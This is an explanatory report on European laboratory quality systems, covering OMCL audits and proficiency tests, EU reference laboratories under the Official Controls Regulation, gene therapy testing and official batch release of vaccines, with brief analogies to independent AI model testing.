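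A shared error is harder to detect. In the doxycycline exercise, the organisers judged the measured amounts against a consensus value. If most participants use the same faulty reference standard, as in the sitagliptin example, the laboratory with the right answer may get the worst score. Organisers can avoid this by taking the assigned value from an independent method, where one exists.

Setting the assigned value would be the main difficulty in joint AI exercises too. Since weak elicitation lowers a model's score, the highest score from a competent laboratory may be closer to the model's actual capability than the average score.

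### Whether colleagues audit too gently

Auditors in a joint audit probably soften their reports at times, because their own laboratories will need an audit within a few years. They also meet the people they inspect at annual meetings and may work with them on other projects. Another possible reason is that finding serious faults could leave the network without a laboratory it needs.

The nine-month gaps between attestations show that the network was somewhat lax about deadlines, but they do not show that auditors overlooked faults. The total of 239 audits does not show whether they did either, because it does not include how many laboratories did badly.

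Each of the network's audit teams includes an EDQM coordinator, and software now helps to select the auditors, which makes it harder for a laboratory to be audited by its friends. According to the EDQM, the French certification body AFNOR regularly audits its coordination of the quality programme against ISO 9001, a general management standard. AFNOR's audits offer reassurance about how the laboratory audits are organised, but little about the auditors' judgement. Joint visits with a national accreditation body probably help more, since outsiders see the same laboratory on the same days, but the laboratory has to agree to them.

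National measurement institutes, which maintain each country's measurement standards, have a stronger arrangement. They too rely on ISO/IEC 17025, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures notes in a report to the standard's publishers (BIPM, 2026). When an institute wants others to recognise its measurements, experts from its own region review the claim first. According to the BIPM, the institute must resolve any problems they raise before other regions can review the claim. Neighbouring institutes therefore cannot approve each other's work on their own. A new testing network with members on several continents could copy this at modest cost.

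Proficiency tests offer the best protection against lenient auditing by colleagues. An auditor can excuse a missing record, but the organiser of a proficiency test calculates every laboratory's z-score in the same way. The EDQM also presented the poor albumin results at the network's annual meeting, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to protect its members. But it ran only ten proficiency studies in 2023, so most of the methods an OMCL uses in a year are not tested this way.

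## Appointing reference laboratories for food and feed

Food laboratories have less freedom than medicines laboratories. An official laboratory must enter a comparison test if a reference laboratory above it asks, and it can lose its official status if it performs poorly and does not correct the problem. These rules come from Regulation (EU) 2017/625, the Official Controls Regulation, which also covers animal feed, animal health and plant health. The details here follow the consolidated text of 5 January 2025 (EUR-Lex, 2025).

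### Three tiers and who appoints them

A country's competent authority, usually its food authority, appoints the official laboratories (Article 37). The appointment must be in writing and describe the laboratory's tasks. The laboratory must have suitable equipment, enough trained staff, no conflict of interest, and ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for the methods it uses in official work. It must also deliver results on time. The authority may choose a laboratory in another EU or European Economic Area (EEA) country if that country has already appointed it and the authority can arrange audits there.

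There are exceptions. A laboratory that only looks for *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm in meat, can work under supervision without accreditation. If no official laboratory in the EU or EEA can carry out a new or very unusual test, the authority may turn to one that does not meet the conditions. (AI evaluators would need that exception often.)

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the accreditation rules for all three tiers to allow more exceptions. According to a summary on the Bangladesh Trade Portal, the Commission could allow laboratories that are accredited to a similar standard, or that are not accredited for every method they use. This would help in fields where few laboratories are accredited, but it would weaken the only check that laboratories in all three tiers now share.

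The next tier up is the national reference laboratory (NRL). Each member state must name at least one NRL for every EU reference laboratory (EURL) the Commission has selected, so each country has dozens of roles to fill. Large agencies hold many of these roles. The Austrian agency AGES has five in plant health alone, for insects and mites, nematodes, bacteria, fungi and viruses. A small country can appoint a laboratory abroad, and one laboratory may serve several states. The Luxembourg government's *European Union Reference Laboratories (EU-RL) / National Reference Laboratories (NRL)* (2023) lists Sciensano, a Belgian institute, as Luxembourg's NRL for African horse sickness and African swine fever.

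The Commission first decides that a field needs an EURL because official controls there depend on uniform methods and reliable results (Article 92). It then chooses a laboratory through a public selection and appoints it either for a limited term of at least five years or subject to regular review (Article 93). EURLs and NRLs must be impartial and free of conflicts of interest. The Commission can inspect an EURL and, after hearing its comments, withdraw the appointment (Article 99).

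### A year in pesticide residues

Several EURLs divide the work on pesticide residues. The University of Almería in Spain leads on fruit and vegetables, and the Technical University of Denmark on cereals and animal feed. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision on the financing of the Programme* (2024) lists the field's tasks for 2025 to 2027. The EURLs develop methods, train the NRLs, update a shared guide on quality control and advise on maximum residue levels, the legal limits for pesticides in food.

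They also help to prepare the EU's sampling plan. The Commission adopted the plan for 2027 to 2029 on 31 March 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/748* (2026), which gave laboratories nine months to get ready for the first year's samples.

Laboratories sometimes have to prepare for a new substance. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) forms when certain pesticides and refrigerant gases break down. The Commission has requested an EU-wide proficiency test on it for official laboratories, and the European Food Safety Authority has recommended more monitoring, according to EU Transition Pathways' *EFSA's 2024 pesticide residue report*. Testing the laboratories as monitoring grows makes sense, because otherwise an apparent difference in TFA levels between two countries might come only from differences between their laboratories.

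An official laboratory must follow a set order when choosing a method for a new substance. If EU rules set a method, or the performance a method must reach, the laboratory has to follow them (Article 34). Otherwise, it uses an internationally recognised method or a validated one from the EURL. Methods from national rules or the NRL come next, along with others that laboratories have properly validated. In an urgent case where none of these exists, the NRL may use another method until a suitable one has been validated. This is far quicker than the pharmacopoeia's normal route, but a business can more easily dispute a result from an unvalidated method.

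Once the EURL has a working method, it sends the details to the NRLs, supplies reference materials and runs training courses. The NRLs pass the information on to official laboratories. Accreditation need not delay use of the method, because a laboratory can be accredited with a flexible scope, which allows it to add methods it has validated itself without waiting for the assessors to return.

The comparison test checks whether all this has worked. In 2025 the Danish EURL organised one on rye kernels, and the final report, *Proficiency Test on pesticide residue rye kernels* (Poulsen and Ninga, 2025), appeared that December. In such a test, a laboratory must identify the pesticides in the grain and measure how much of each there is, so it can fail by missing one. Almería has run a yearly test for its own field since 2004.

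The EURL must then follow up the results and report them to the Commission and the member states. EURL-MP, the EURL for mycotoxins (poisons that moulds produce), has a *Follow-up protocol* (2019) for NRLs that underperform in a proficiency test or do not cooperate.

Only the country that appointed a national reference laboratory can dismiss it; an EU reference laboratory cannot. If an audit shows that the national laboratory is underperforming in comparison tests and it does not take timely action, the national authority must withdraw the laboratory's appointment at once, either completely or for certain tasks. The same rule applies to official laboratories.

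The audit is probably the weak point in this arrangement. The national authority organises it, and may skip it if it considers the accreditation assessment sufficient. A government with only one laboratory in a field may also hesitate to withdraw its appointment, even though it could appoint one abroad.

### What the top tier costs

The EU gives direct grants to 44 EU reference laboratories (EURLs) and four reference centres for animal welfare and breeding, and covers all their eligible costs, according to *EU Reference Laboratories for Animal and Plant Health, Food and Feed* by HaDEA, the EU agency that handles the grants. In March 2019, Agence Europe's *Five EU reference laboratories designated in phytosanitary sector* put the total of EURLs at more than fifty. Part of the difference may be EURLs inside the Commission's own research centre, which would not need such a grant.

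The budget for all of them is €66.3 million for 2025 to 2027, with a ceiling of €22.1 million a year. That averages about €460,000 a year for each of the 48 recipients. The University of Almería's *EURL-FV-UAL2025-2027* lists 12 people and funding of €1,464,011.50 over three years, or about €488,000 a year, which is close to the average. An equal split would leave about €41,000 a year per person before equipment and travel, so many of them probably work on the project part-time or have other funding.

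For comparison, the same EU programme set aside €108.5 million in 2025 alone for emergency measures against animal diseases and plant pests. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly three times the annual budget of all the EURLs combined. But the institute tests models itself, whereas the EURL grants mainly pay for methods, training and comparison tests. Member states must finance their own NRLs, and the official laboratories do most of the routine testing. So the EU figure is a fair guide to the cost of coordinating a network, but it understates the cost of running one.

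### How a business can contest a result

A business can lose a whole consignment because of a failed test, so Article 35 gives it the right to a second expert opinion at its own expense.

If an official laboratory finds too much of a pesticide in a shipment of imported peppers, the importer has the right to ask another qualified expert to review the documents. The expert might check how the inspector took and labelled the sample, how the laboratory calibrated its instrument, and whether the result exceeds the limit by more than the measurement uncertainty. The right covers only this review. If the review leads to a dispute, EU law lets each country decide whether the importer may pay for a new analysis at another official laboratory.

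A new analysis also requires some of the original sample. Peppers rot, and contamination can be uneven, so testing other peppers from the shipment could give a different result even if neither laboratory made a mistake. If the importer asks at the time of sampling, the inspector must take enough for a second test or, if that is not feasible, tell the importer so.

Authorities can still act on a risk while a business contests a result. An importer normally has up to 60 days to destroy, return or treat goods that an authority has refused at the border. The authority may extend this deadline to wait for a second opinion on the result, but only if the delay does no harm. Businesses also have the right to a second opinion when inspectors buy samples online without identifying themselves.

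An AI developer that disputed a public test would want a similar procedure. Complete records of the prompts, settings and answers would allow a review of the documents. Repeating the test would require the exact version of the model, and the developer usually has the only copy of a closed model. The company contesting the result would then control the sample. The food rules avoid this problem by having the inspector take the sample.

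### A hierarchy compared with a network of peers

The food system makes responsibility clear. An official laboratory with a question about pesticides in rye knows which national reference laboratory to ask, and that laboratory knows which EU reference laboratory to ask. Laboratories must take part in comparison tests when asked, and every country must name a reference laboratory for each field. The Commission can also have laboratories across the EU test for the same thing at once, as it did with DNA tests after the 2013 horsemeat fraud.

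The drawback is that each field depends heavily on one host. The Commission's Joint Research Centre hosted the EURLs for heavy metals, mycotoxins and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (pollutants that form in smoke) from 2006, then gave notice that it would stop on 1 January 2018. The Commission opened the search for successors on 23 January 2017, according to 3tres3's *New EU reference laboratories in the field of contaminants* (2018). The Dutch institute RIKILT, which took over mycotoxins, was to start only in March 2018, as FoodNavigator's *RIKILT, DTU Food and CVUA Freiburg to take over JRC EURL responsibilities* (2018) reported. This apparently left a gap of about two months, even though the search had begun eleven months before the Centre was due to stop.

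Brexit caused a larger upheaval. British laboratories had led EU work on several animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright and avian influenza at Weybridge. The regulation is written for EURLs in member states, so the Commission had to find new hosts regardless of the British laboratories' quality. It assigned the foot-and-mouth role jointly to a French and a Belgian institute, and the avian influenza role to an institute in Padua. The Commission can transfer the title on a set date, but virus collections and experienced staff are harder to replace.

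Britain may soon follow the EU's food rules again. The European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* covers food, feed and official controls. It would involve continuing alignment with EU rules, as Fella (2026) describes in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*. The agreement will not take effect until March 2028, according to Harvey (2026) in *UK-EU SPS agreement*. Following the rules would not by itself bring an EU reference laboratory back to Britain, since the Commission selects the hosts.

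The medicines network is less vulnerable to a political break of this kind. Its secretariat belongs to the Council of Europe, so a country can leave the EU and remain in the general network, although it loses access to the programmes for EU and EEA members. The network is weaker when its members disagree, as in the dispute over whether every laboratory needs a joint audit. In food control, the regulation would settle such a question. The peer network also depends on a central body, the EDQM, which organises its audits and proficiency tests.

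A worldwide group of AI testing bodies could not easily copy the food hierarchy, because no authority could appoint the top tier. The EU could appoint one within its own borders. Given what happened in 2018 and after Brexit, it would be wise to appoint a deputy for each field from the start.

### Shared hosts in public health

The EU's newest reference laboratories support the public health laboratories that test samples from patients, and each is a partnership of several institutes, according to ESWI's *Health preparedness*. For example, Denmark's Statens Serum Institut leads the one for food- and water-borne bacteria with help from a Dutch institute. Food Safety News' *EU announces bacteria, virus, and parasite lab leaders* (2024) reports that the appointments last seven years and that the EU4Health programme funds them. If one partner withdrew, the others could continue the work while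 the Commission looked for a replacement.

The legal basis is a separate law, Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) coordinates the laboratories, according to its *Three new European Union reference laboratories are now operational* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission had appointed ten laboratories. Six started work in January 2025 and three in January 2026, and the tenth is due to start in January 2027. Four more should follow in 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU infectious diseases meeting spotlights gaps in lab network cooperation* (2026).

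That article covers a two-day meeting in Stockholm in April 2026, where representatives of all the public health EURLs met EU officials and the World Health Organization. Participants discussed closer cooperation within the network, more consistent coordination, priorities for laboratory support and ways to make the network more useful to member states. The article does not list specific gaps, despite its headline. The topics discussed were basic ones for a network whose first members had been working for over a year.

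Cooperation with the food laboratories may be harder still. In a *Salmonella* outbreak, public health laboratories examine bacteria from patients and food laboratories examine bacteria from suspect products. Investigators can link the two only if the results are comparable. As laboratories move to whole-genome sequencing, the European Commission has made it a priority for the food EURLs to agree on common procedures for genetic typing. The public health EURLs would have to use compatible procedures, but they work under a different law, coordinator and budget.

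## Dividing specialist work among medicines laboratories of unequal size

The European Commission appoints a reference laboratory for each field of food control, but nobody assigns specialisms to OMCLs. Each government decides how many people its own OMCL employs and what equipment it buys. The division of work has developed from those national decisions, manufacturers' requests and advice from the EDQM.

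The more specialised the work, the fewer laboratories do it. Most of the figures below come from the EDQM's annual report for 2023. The vaccine figure comes from *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* (Milne, Wagner and colleagues, 2023), and the figure for radioactive medicines comes from the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025).

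| Work | OMCLs taking part | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the substance in an unlabelled sample | 29 | 2023 |
| Testing medicines that several countries approved together | 28 | 2023 |
| Releasing vaccine batches | 11 | 2021 |
| Gene therapy working group | 11 | 2023 |
| Testing radioactive medicines | 1 | 2024 |

Sharing the work gives each country far more results than it could produce alone. From 2002 to 2015, a country that tested one jointly approved medicine received results for nine others on average, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *OMCL Network meets higher demand for independent experimental testing*. The real benefit is probably somewhat smaller, because a result is of little use in a country where the product is not sold.

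### Laboratories in Denmark, Cyprus and Britain

The Danish OMCL had 34 employees in 2025, divided into a chemical team, a biological team and a team for regulatory tasks such as checking labels. It can do some advanced work itself, including measuring the strength of biological medicines in living cells. It also sent 11 products to other OMCLs in 2024 and six in 2025. The Danish Medicines Agency keeps an extra pack of each so that its own staff can check the label while the other laboratory analyses the medicine. This split is sensible because a foreign chemist would struggle to assess a leaflet in Danish.

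In Cyprus, the State General Laboratory tests medicines along with many other products. Its *Annual Report 2022* lists 19 laboratories with a shared quality assurance unit. Five of them tested all consumer products that year, and the report includes cosmetics, toys and household chemicals alongside medicines. This arrangement spreads the cost of management, but it probably leaves few people for any one type of medicine.

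Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) tests a much narrower range of products. Its *Control Testing of Biological Medicines* describes a national laboratory for vaccines, blood products and the donated plasma used to make blood products. NIBSC's testers work alongside scientists who develop reference materials, so the institute can draw on much deeper knowledge of these products than a general laboratory could.

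Budgets are hard to compare across such different institutions. The Danish OMCL's 2025 report gives no budget, and any total for the Cypriot laboratory would include its food work.

### How a laboratory comes to specialise

A national industry gives a laboratory regular samples and a reason to invest. The Cypriot laboratory tests medicines that local companies make for export, and the State General Laboratory's *Annual Report 2018* credits this testing with helping the industry to develop and trade. But a laboratory that sees itself as helping exporters may find it harder to fail their products.

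A laboratory's expertise in a field can bring it more work in that field. Danish OMCL staff sit on the European Pharmacopoeia's working party on monoclonal antibodies, a class of biological medicines. In 2025 their laboratory tried out four methods for the draft monograph on one such antibody, adalimumab. In other fields, work goes to laboratories with the necessary equipment, such as the special facilities that radioactive medicines require.

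Vaccine manufacturers choose which OMCL will check their batches, so early contact with them matters most. In July 2020 the network gave developers of COVID-19 vaccines a list of OMCLs and the techniques each could perform. Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut became a testing laboratory for both mRNA and adenovirus vaccines, as *Batch testing as an essential pillar of the supply* describes. A laboratory that tests the first product of a new type gains equipment and experience that make it an obvious choice for the next.

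A company can choose which laboratory tests its medicine, but the laboratory must have passed an outside audit and must perform the tests that the member states have agreed on. These requirements reduce the risk that a company will seek out a lenient laboratory.

### Bringing in a new method

Milne describes how the EDQM advises OMCLs to prepare for a new vaccine or blood product. The network first identifies laboratories that might be able to run the tests and gives the manufacturer their contact details. The manufacturer then supplies its procedures and materials, including the critical reagents the test needs to work, and forecasts how many batches it will send each year. The forecast helps a laboratory decide whether to buy an instrument or train more staff.

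The EDQM recommends that at least two OMCLs should be able to test each product. The two laboratories should meet the manufacturer together so that each hears the answers to the other's questions. One laboratory can introduce the method first and then train the second, whose staff may visit to see the test in use. If many laboratories need a technique, the network can run a course, as it has for tests on living cells.

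The main advantage of a staggered start is that one laboratory is ready when the product goes on sale. Transferring the methods normally takes 12 to 18 months, mostly while regulators are still assessing the product. During the pandemic the laboratories had only a few months, and they finished in four weeks in one case. Milne and colleagues, who work for the EDQM and several OMCLs, write that a laboratory has always been ready for the first approved batches.

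Preparing early can waste money. In 2020 nobody knew which COVID-19 vaccines would succeed, so some governments risked paying for equipment and training to test products that might never be approved. The laboratories also depended on the manufacturers' cooperation. Some companies, especially those new to the European system, were slow to make firm arrangements, and some were very reluctant to share information.

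A second laboratory that learns from the first may also copy its mistakes. Comparing results with the manufacturer's own result for the same batch can help reveal these mistakes, unless they came from the manufacturer's instructions.

### Sharing the work on gene therapy

Gene therapies treat disease by delivering genetic material into a patient's cells. Testing them requires skills that few OMCLs had when the first products appeared. The network set up a working group so that laboratories working on gene therapy could save time and resources by sharing knowledge and technology, according to EDQM's *Gene therapy*. The group meets once a year and held its 13th meeting in Copenhagen in 2023, which suggests it began around 2011.

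Many gene therapies use an adeno-associated virus (AAV) to carry the gene. Doctors set the dose by the number of viral genomes, so a laboratory has to count them. The usual technique is quantitative PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA again and again. The amount roughly doubles in each cycle, and the instrument records how many cycles the sample needs to reach a set signal. The laboratory compares this with a DNA standard of known concentration:

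genomes in sample ≈ genomes in standard × 2^(cycles for standard − cycles for sample)

If the standard needs 20 cycles and the sample needs 17, the sample contained about eight (2³) times as many genomes. An error of one cycle in the standard would double or halve every result. Martinez-Fernandez de la Camara, McClements and MacLaren (2021), in *Accurate Quantification of AAV Vector Genomes by Quantitative PCR*, found that the physical form of the standard's DNA significantly affects accuracy.

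Such details can produce large differences in results. In a British pilot study, the national medicines regulator and the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a research organisation, sent AAV material to several laboratories. The regulator found that results from the analytical methods varied between sites, sometimes by a factor of 100. These were research laboratories, so the figure does not show how OMCLs would perform, but it explains why the OMCLs wanted a common method.

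The working group responded with a joint study of quantitative PCR. *Validation of a qPCR method for determination of viral genome titres* (Ridoux, Laurens and colleagues, 2023) describes a validated method for products based on AAV2, one type of adeno-associated virus. Other OMCLs can now start from that method instead of each developing their own.

*Genome concentration, characterization, and integrity analysis of recombinant adeno-associated viral vectors* reports that a newer technique, droplet digital PCR, gives counts that are more precise and vary less between users. But there is still no universally accepted stretch of DNA to count, because each product carries a different gene and different control sequences.

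In 2023 the group also finished a white paper on the difficulties of testing gene therapies within the network. Potency is probably one of the hardest problems. *Potency testing of cell and gene therapy products* explains that a potency test should reflect how the product works in the body and should ideally match its effect in patients. A therapy that supplies a clotting factor would therefore need a different test from one that treats an eye disease. Laboratories can use a shared method to count genomes in many products, but potency tests may need specialists for each product.

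Common written standards came later. The European Pharmacopoeia now has a general monograph on gene therapy medicines and an accompanying chapter, which the EDQM presented in the online course *Advancements in gene therapy* in December 2024.

### One specialist or several

If a manufacturer makes 40 batches of a product a year, a single OMCL testing every batch would run the test almost every week. If five OMCLs shared the batches equally, each would run it about once every six weeks, so its staff would get less practice, and the network would have to pay for five sets of equipment and training.

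With only one laboratory, though, a product has no tester whenever that laboratory is closed. If it is closed for a random 5% of the year, that is about 18 days. With two such laboratories, both would be closed at once for less than one day a year on average. A third or fourth therefore adds little unless there are too many batches for two.

The calculation assumes that the two laboratories close for unrelated reasons. In practice they may both be waiting for the same reagent from the same manufacturer. During the pandemic, high demand for basic supplies such as pipette tips and cell growth medium forced some OMCLs to look for new suppliers. (Two AI testing bodies would have the same problem if a developer withdrew access to its model.)

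The network lost its only laboratory for radioactive medicines, the Danish OMCL, at the start of 2025. Hospitals use these medicines mainly for scans, and often prepare them by adding the radioactive substance technetium-99m to a kit. The Danish OMCL tested the purity of the prepared medicine. It also checked whether the manufacturer had prepared the kit according to the instructions given to hospitals, since otherwise the company's tests might not apply to what patients received. It sometimes worked at the request of other OMCLs, and it shared all its results with the network.

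In August 2024 the Danish official medicines control laboratory (OMCL) learned that its work on radioactive medicines would end on 1 January 2025, because the Danish government was cutting 1,000 full-time posts across the state. That left the network less than five months to find a replacement. The team spent much of 2024 closing down. The laboratory's 2025 report no longer includes radioactive medicines in its scope and lists nothing under "Difficulties encountered". A government that closes a specialist laboratory keeps all the savings while other countries share the loss, so it has little reason to keep the laboratory open for its neighbours.

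Small states are the most exposed to such decisions. They can send samples abroad for analyses they could not afford at home, but they have to accept another laboratory's priorities and waiting times. They may also lack anyone who can tell whether a surprising result is plausible. A small OMCL could reduce this risk by keeping a few people who understand the method well enough to question a report.

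A laboratory with spare capacity also needs samples to test, because its staff otherwise get out of practice. In 2024 the Danish OMCL tested how quickly 13 suppositories and vaginal medicines broke up, partly to maintain its experience with the test. All 13 met the requirements, but the checks led to comments on the labelling of five and the documentation of five.

The EDQM's advice to prepare two laboratories looks right for products with many batches. A cheaper arrangement for rare products would be one main laboratory and a deputy that receives a few samples each year and takes part in comparison tests. The network had no such deputy for radioactive medicines.

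### What changed when Britain left

Until the end of 2020, NIBSC tested vaccines and blood products for both the British and the European markets (NIBSC's *Update on Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR) testing*). The trade deal between Britain and the EU did not cover official batch release, so mutual recognition ended with the transition period, as the EDQM announced. The European Medicines Agency had issued guidance in 2019 to prepare companies for this. According to *Brexit*, a news item for manufacturers, an OMCL in the EU could take an earlier British certificate into account but had to issue its own.

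On 1 January 2021 NIBSC became a stand-alone national laboratory, and most batches for Great Britain then needed a British certificate. Northern Ireland continued to accept EU certificates without further testing. NIBSC's staff and equipment had not changed, but its certificates no longer had legal force in the EU. It still offered to test batches for the EU market, but only as a subcontractor to an OMCL there, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Biological products in the post Brexit world* (2020).

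In 2021 the remaining laboratories released about 5,200 batches of vaccine, including more than 1,600 for COVID-19, and Milne and colleagues report that certification caused no delays. The EU had known for years that Britain was leaving, and other OMCLs could already test vaccines. The Danish closure came with far less warning, and no other laboratory could do the work.

Much of the scientific cooperation survived. NIBSC remains a member of the general OMCL network and an observer in the batch release network, where it can exchange confidential information. NIBSC's *Gene Therapy* also describes the institute as a member of the gene therapy working group.

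Britain and the EU can still develop methods together, but a manufacturer selling the same batch in both markets may need two certificates. NIBSC can reduce duplicate testing by taking account of tests from another recognised national laboratory. It decides how much testing to do itself based on the product's risk.

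## Testing each batch of vaccine and blood product once for all of Europe

Under Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR), a manufacturer needs only one round of official testing and one certificate for a batch of vaccine within the European Economic Area (Milne). Once an Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) in one country has checked and released the batch, no other member country may repeat that check before sale.

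### Why each batch needs its own check

The Council of the EU's text of the new EU medicines directive (2026) defines a batch as all the units made from the same initial quantity of material through the same manufacturing steps. Two batches of an ordinary tablet should hardly differ, because the company starts from a chemical it can describe completely. Most vaccines come from viruses, bacteria or cultured cells, and blood products come from donors, so the starting material varies, and a factory can follow its approved process exactly and still produce a weak batch. Test results vary too, because measurements that rely on living cells are more scattered than those from a titration.

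A weak vaccine is also hard to notice in use. A child who received one looks no different from a protected child until an outbreak. By then doctors may have used the whole batch, which can contain millions of doses.

The main worry with blood products is infection. Manufacturers mix plasma from many donors into a pool, and one infected donation can contaminate every product made from that pool. OMCLs therefore check the pools as well as the finished products. The model certificate in EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024) lists tests for HIV, the hepatitis A, B, C and E viruses and parvovirus B19.

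(Copies of an AI model are identical, so the nearest equivalent of a new batch is a new version of the model.)

### What Article 114 allows and forbids

Article 114 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) lets a member state require samples from each batch before sale. Among vaccines and other immunological medicines, this applies to live vaccines, products for infants and other at-risk groups, and products for public vaccination programmes. It also applies to new products and products made with new technology, but only for a transitional period. The article gives states a similar power over medicines made from human blood or plasma.

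No state has to use this power, though most EU states use it for vaccines. Once one state has checked a batch, all the others must accept that check. They cannot ask the company for the batch's production record, according to the EDQM procedure. They can still buy the vaccine and test it once it is on the market.

The laboratory has 60 days to finish. Under Article 114 the period starts when the laboratory receives the samples, but under the procedure it starts only once the laboratory also has the production record and any fee. Samples often arrive well before the record, so the two start dates can be far apart. Milne and colleagues report that OMCLs normally issue the certificate within one to seven working days of receiving the completed record.

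The EU has adopted Directive (EU) 2026/2649 to replace the 2001 directive. It appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Article 114 of the 2001 directive therefore still governs batch release. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) describes the reform's aims as preventing shortages, improving access to treatments and boosting innovation. These aims do not obviously call for a change to batch release, but they do not rule one out. Laboratories and manufacturers should compare the new directive's wording with Article 114 early, because a laboratory can need two years to prepare for a new vaccine.

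### One batch from the factory to the market

Suppose a company wants to sell an mRNA vaccine in Spain and Poland, and both countries require the check. The company chooses an OMCL before it applies for authorisation, and the laboratory learns the test methods while regulators assess the vaccine.

When the first batch is ready, the company starts its own quality control and sends samples to the OMCL at the same time. The vials should carry their final labels and be representative of the batch. The laboratory then runs the tests in the network's guideline for that type of vaccine. For COVID-19 vaccines, the guidelines published by July 2022 required the following:

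| Type of vaccine | Tests by the OMCL |
|---|---|
| mRNA | Appearance, identity, potency, integrity |
| Adenovirus | Appearance, identity, potency |
| Recombinant protein | Appearance, identity, potency, purity |
| Inactivated virus | Appearance, identity, potency |

Integrity matters for an mRNA vaccine because broken strands may not work. Potency is on every list.

When the company finishes its own tests, it sends the OMCL its protocol, a record of how it made and tested the batch. By then the laboratory should have its own results, so it only has to review the protocol. If the protocol and the results meet the approved limits, the laboratory issues the certificate.

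The company sends a copy to the Spanish and Polish authorities, with a form giving the number of containers and the intended date of sale. It may start selling if they raise no objection within seven working days. The OMCL keeps its records for ten years after the batch expires.

If the batch fails, the laboratory sends the company a notice of non-compliance. It also uses a confidential channel to alert contacts in the other member states, the European Medicines Agency, the European Commission and the EDQM. Other states can ask for the technical details.

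Testing in parallel lets a company that learns of a bad result withdraw the batch before the official check is complete, and the withdrawal may not count as a failure. The procedure tries to close this loophole by requiring the OMCL to tell the network anyway, so that the company cannot quietly take the same batch to another laboratory.

A certificate cannot be recalled, but if a serious fault later leads to a recall of the batch, the OMCL can issue a notice that nobody should use the certificate for further distribution.

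### Why the laboratory repeats only some tests

A company's authorisation file contains many more tests than an OMCL runs. The member states agree on a subset based on which tests add most to an independent review. Manufacturers can propose tests, but the EDQM makes the final decision, according to Sciensano, the Belgian OMCL. The laboratory checks the results of the remaining tests on paper.

Repeating every test would use more doses and staff time, often to confirm results that nobody had reason to doubt. The network can add tests, known in the procedure as Phase 2 testing, in response to a new factory, a change in the manufacturing process, reports of side effects or a critical inspection report. These tests are temporary unless the network writes them into the guideline.

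The OMCL also verifies the company's method without revalidating it, since regulators have already assessed the evidence that the method works. This saves animals as well as time. Milne advises that if a company has validated a cell-based test to replace an animal test, the OMCL need not repeat the animal test for comparison.

The weakness, as with a shared reference standard, is that the company and the OMCL will both miss whatever the method cannot detect.

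Even a sound method can miss a fault that affects only some vials. Suppose 5% of the vials in a batch are too weak and the laboratory tests ten at random, each on its own. The chance that it picks at least one weak vial is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If 30% of the vials were weak, the chance would be 97%. Batch release is therefore much better at finding widespread faults than scattered ones.

OMCLs sometimes find uneven batches. In an early batch of a COVID-19 vaccine, an OMCL found that potency differed between vials and that some were below the limit. The laboratory and the manufacturer investigated, and regulators rejected part of the batch. The manufacturer then improved its test, and the new version became part of the marketing authorisation. A review of the company's paperwork would probably have missed the problem, because the company's test needed correcting.

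### How many batches pass through, and how many fail

In 2023 the network evaluated about 11,900 finished batches of vaccines and blood products and screened about 12,460 plasma pools, according to the EDQM. The number of COVID-19 vaccine batches fell from over 1,700 in 2022 to about 320 in 2023.

In 2018, OMCLs in 12 member states tested over 4,000 batches of vaccine. The 2023 total also includes blood products, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

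The number of refusals is much harder to establish. Milne and colleagues write that OMCLs rejected "a small number" of COVID-19 batches and that the pattern is similar for other vaccines. Sciensano calls a certificate of non-compliance "a rare event", but neither source gives a percentage. Each OMCL writes an annual report on its batch releases, and the EDQM keeps a database of the outcomes, but only authorities and approved observers can read them.

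Even a published refusal rate would need careful interpretation. It could leave out batches that companies withdrew after a bad result in parallel testing, and these may be the most informative cases. It might also include good batches that failed because of a laboratory error. If the network published refusals, withdrawals and overturned results separately, without naming companies, outsiders could judge the system much better than they can now.

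A hypothetical refusal rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 12 refused batches in 2023.

### Preparing for COVID-19 vaccines

During the pandemic, the network needed to check new products without delaying them. The EDQM began mobilising the laboratories in March 2020. It reached developers partly through the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which was funding vaccine development.

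The network had to decide which tests to require while its laboratories were learning to run them. In November 2020, before the EU had authorised any COVID-19 vaccine, the EDQM published three guidelines listing the tests, a step Milne and colleagues call unprecedented. Early publication let manufacturers and laboratories prepare, and let authorities outside Europe see what a European certificate would cover.

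Laboratories started learning the methods before the companies had fully validated them. This saved months, but the methods could still change. For some vaccines, regulators altered the limits only hours before authorisation, and the laboratories had to adjust.

The choice of tests also saved time. All of them used cells, chemicals or instruments and took between a few hours and a week, whereas tests on animals usually take around 60 days.

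The dates for the first batches show how quickly the certificates followed:

| Vaccine | EU authorisation | Company's first protocol | First certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comirnaty (BioNTech/Pfizer) | 21 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 22 December 2020 |
| Spikevax (Moderna) | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 |
| Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca) | 29 January 2021 | 1 February 2021 | 1 February 2021 |
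| Jcovden (Janssen) | 11 March 2021 | 8 April 2021 | 9 April 2021 |
| Nuvaxovid (Novavax) | 20 December 2021 | 20 February 2022 | 21 February 2022 |
| Valneva's vaccine | 24 June 2022 | 12 August 2022 | 16 August 2022 |

No company waited more than four days for a certificate after submitting its first protocol. The longer waits came between authorisation and submission of the protocol, and lasted two months for Novavax. The laboratories may have caused some of this delay, because a company might hold back its protocol until it knew that the OMCL had finished testing. But the dates fit the network's own account that batch release delayed no vaccine.

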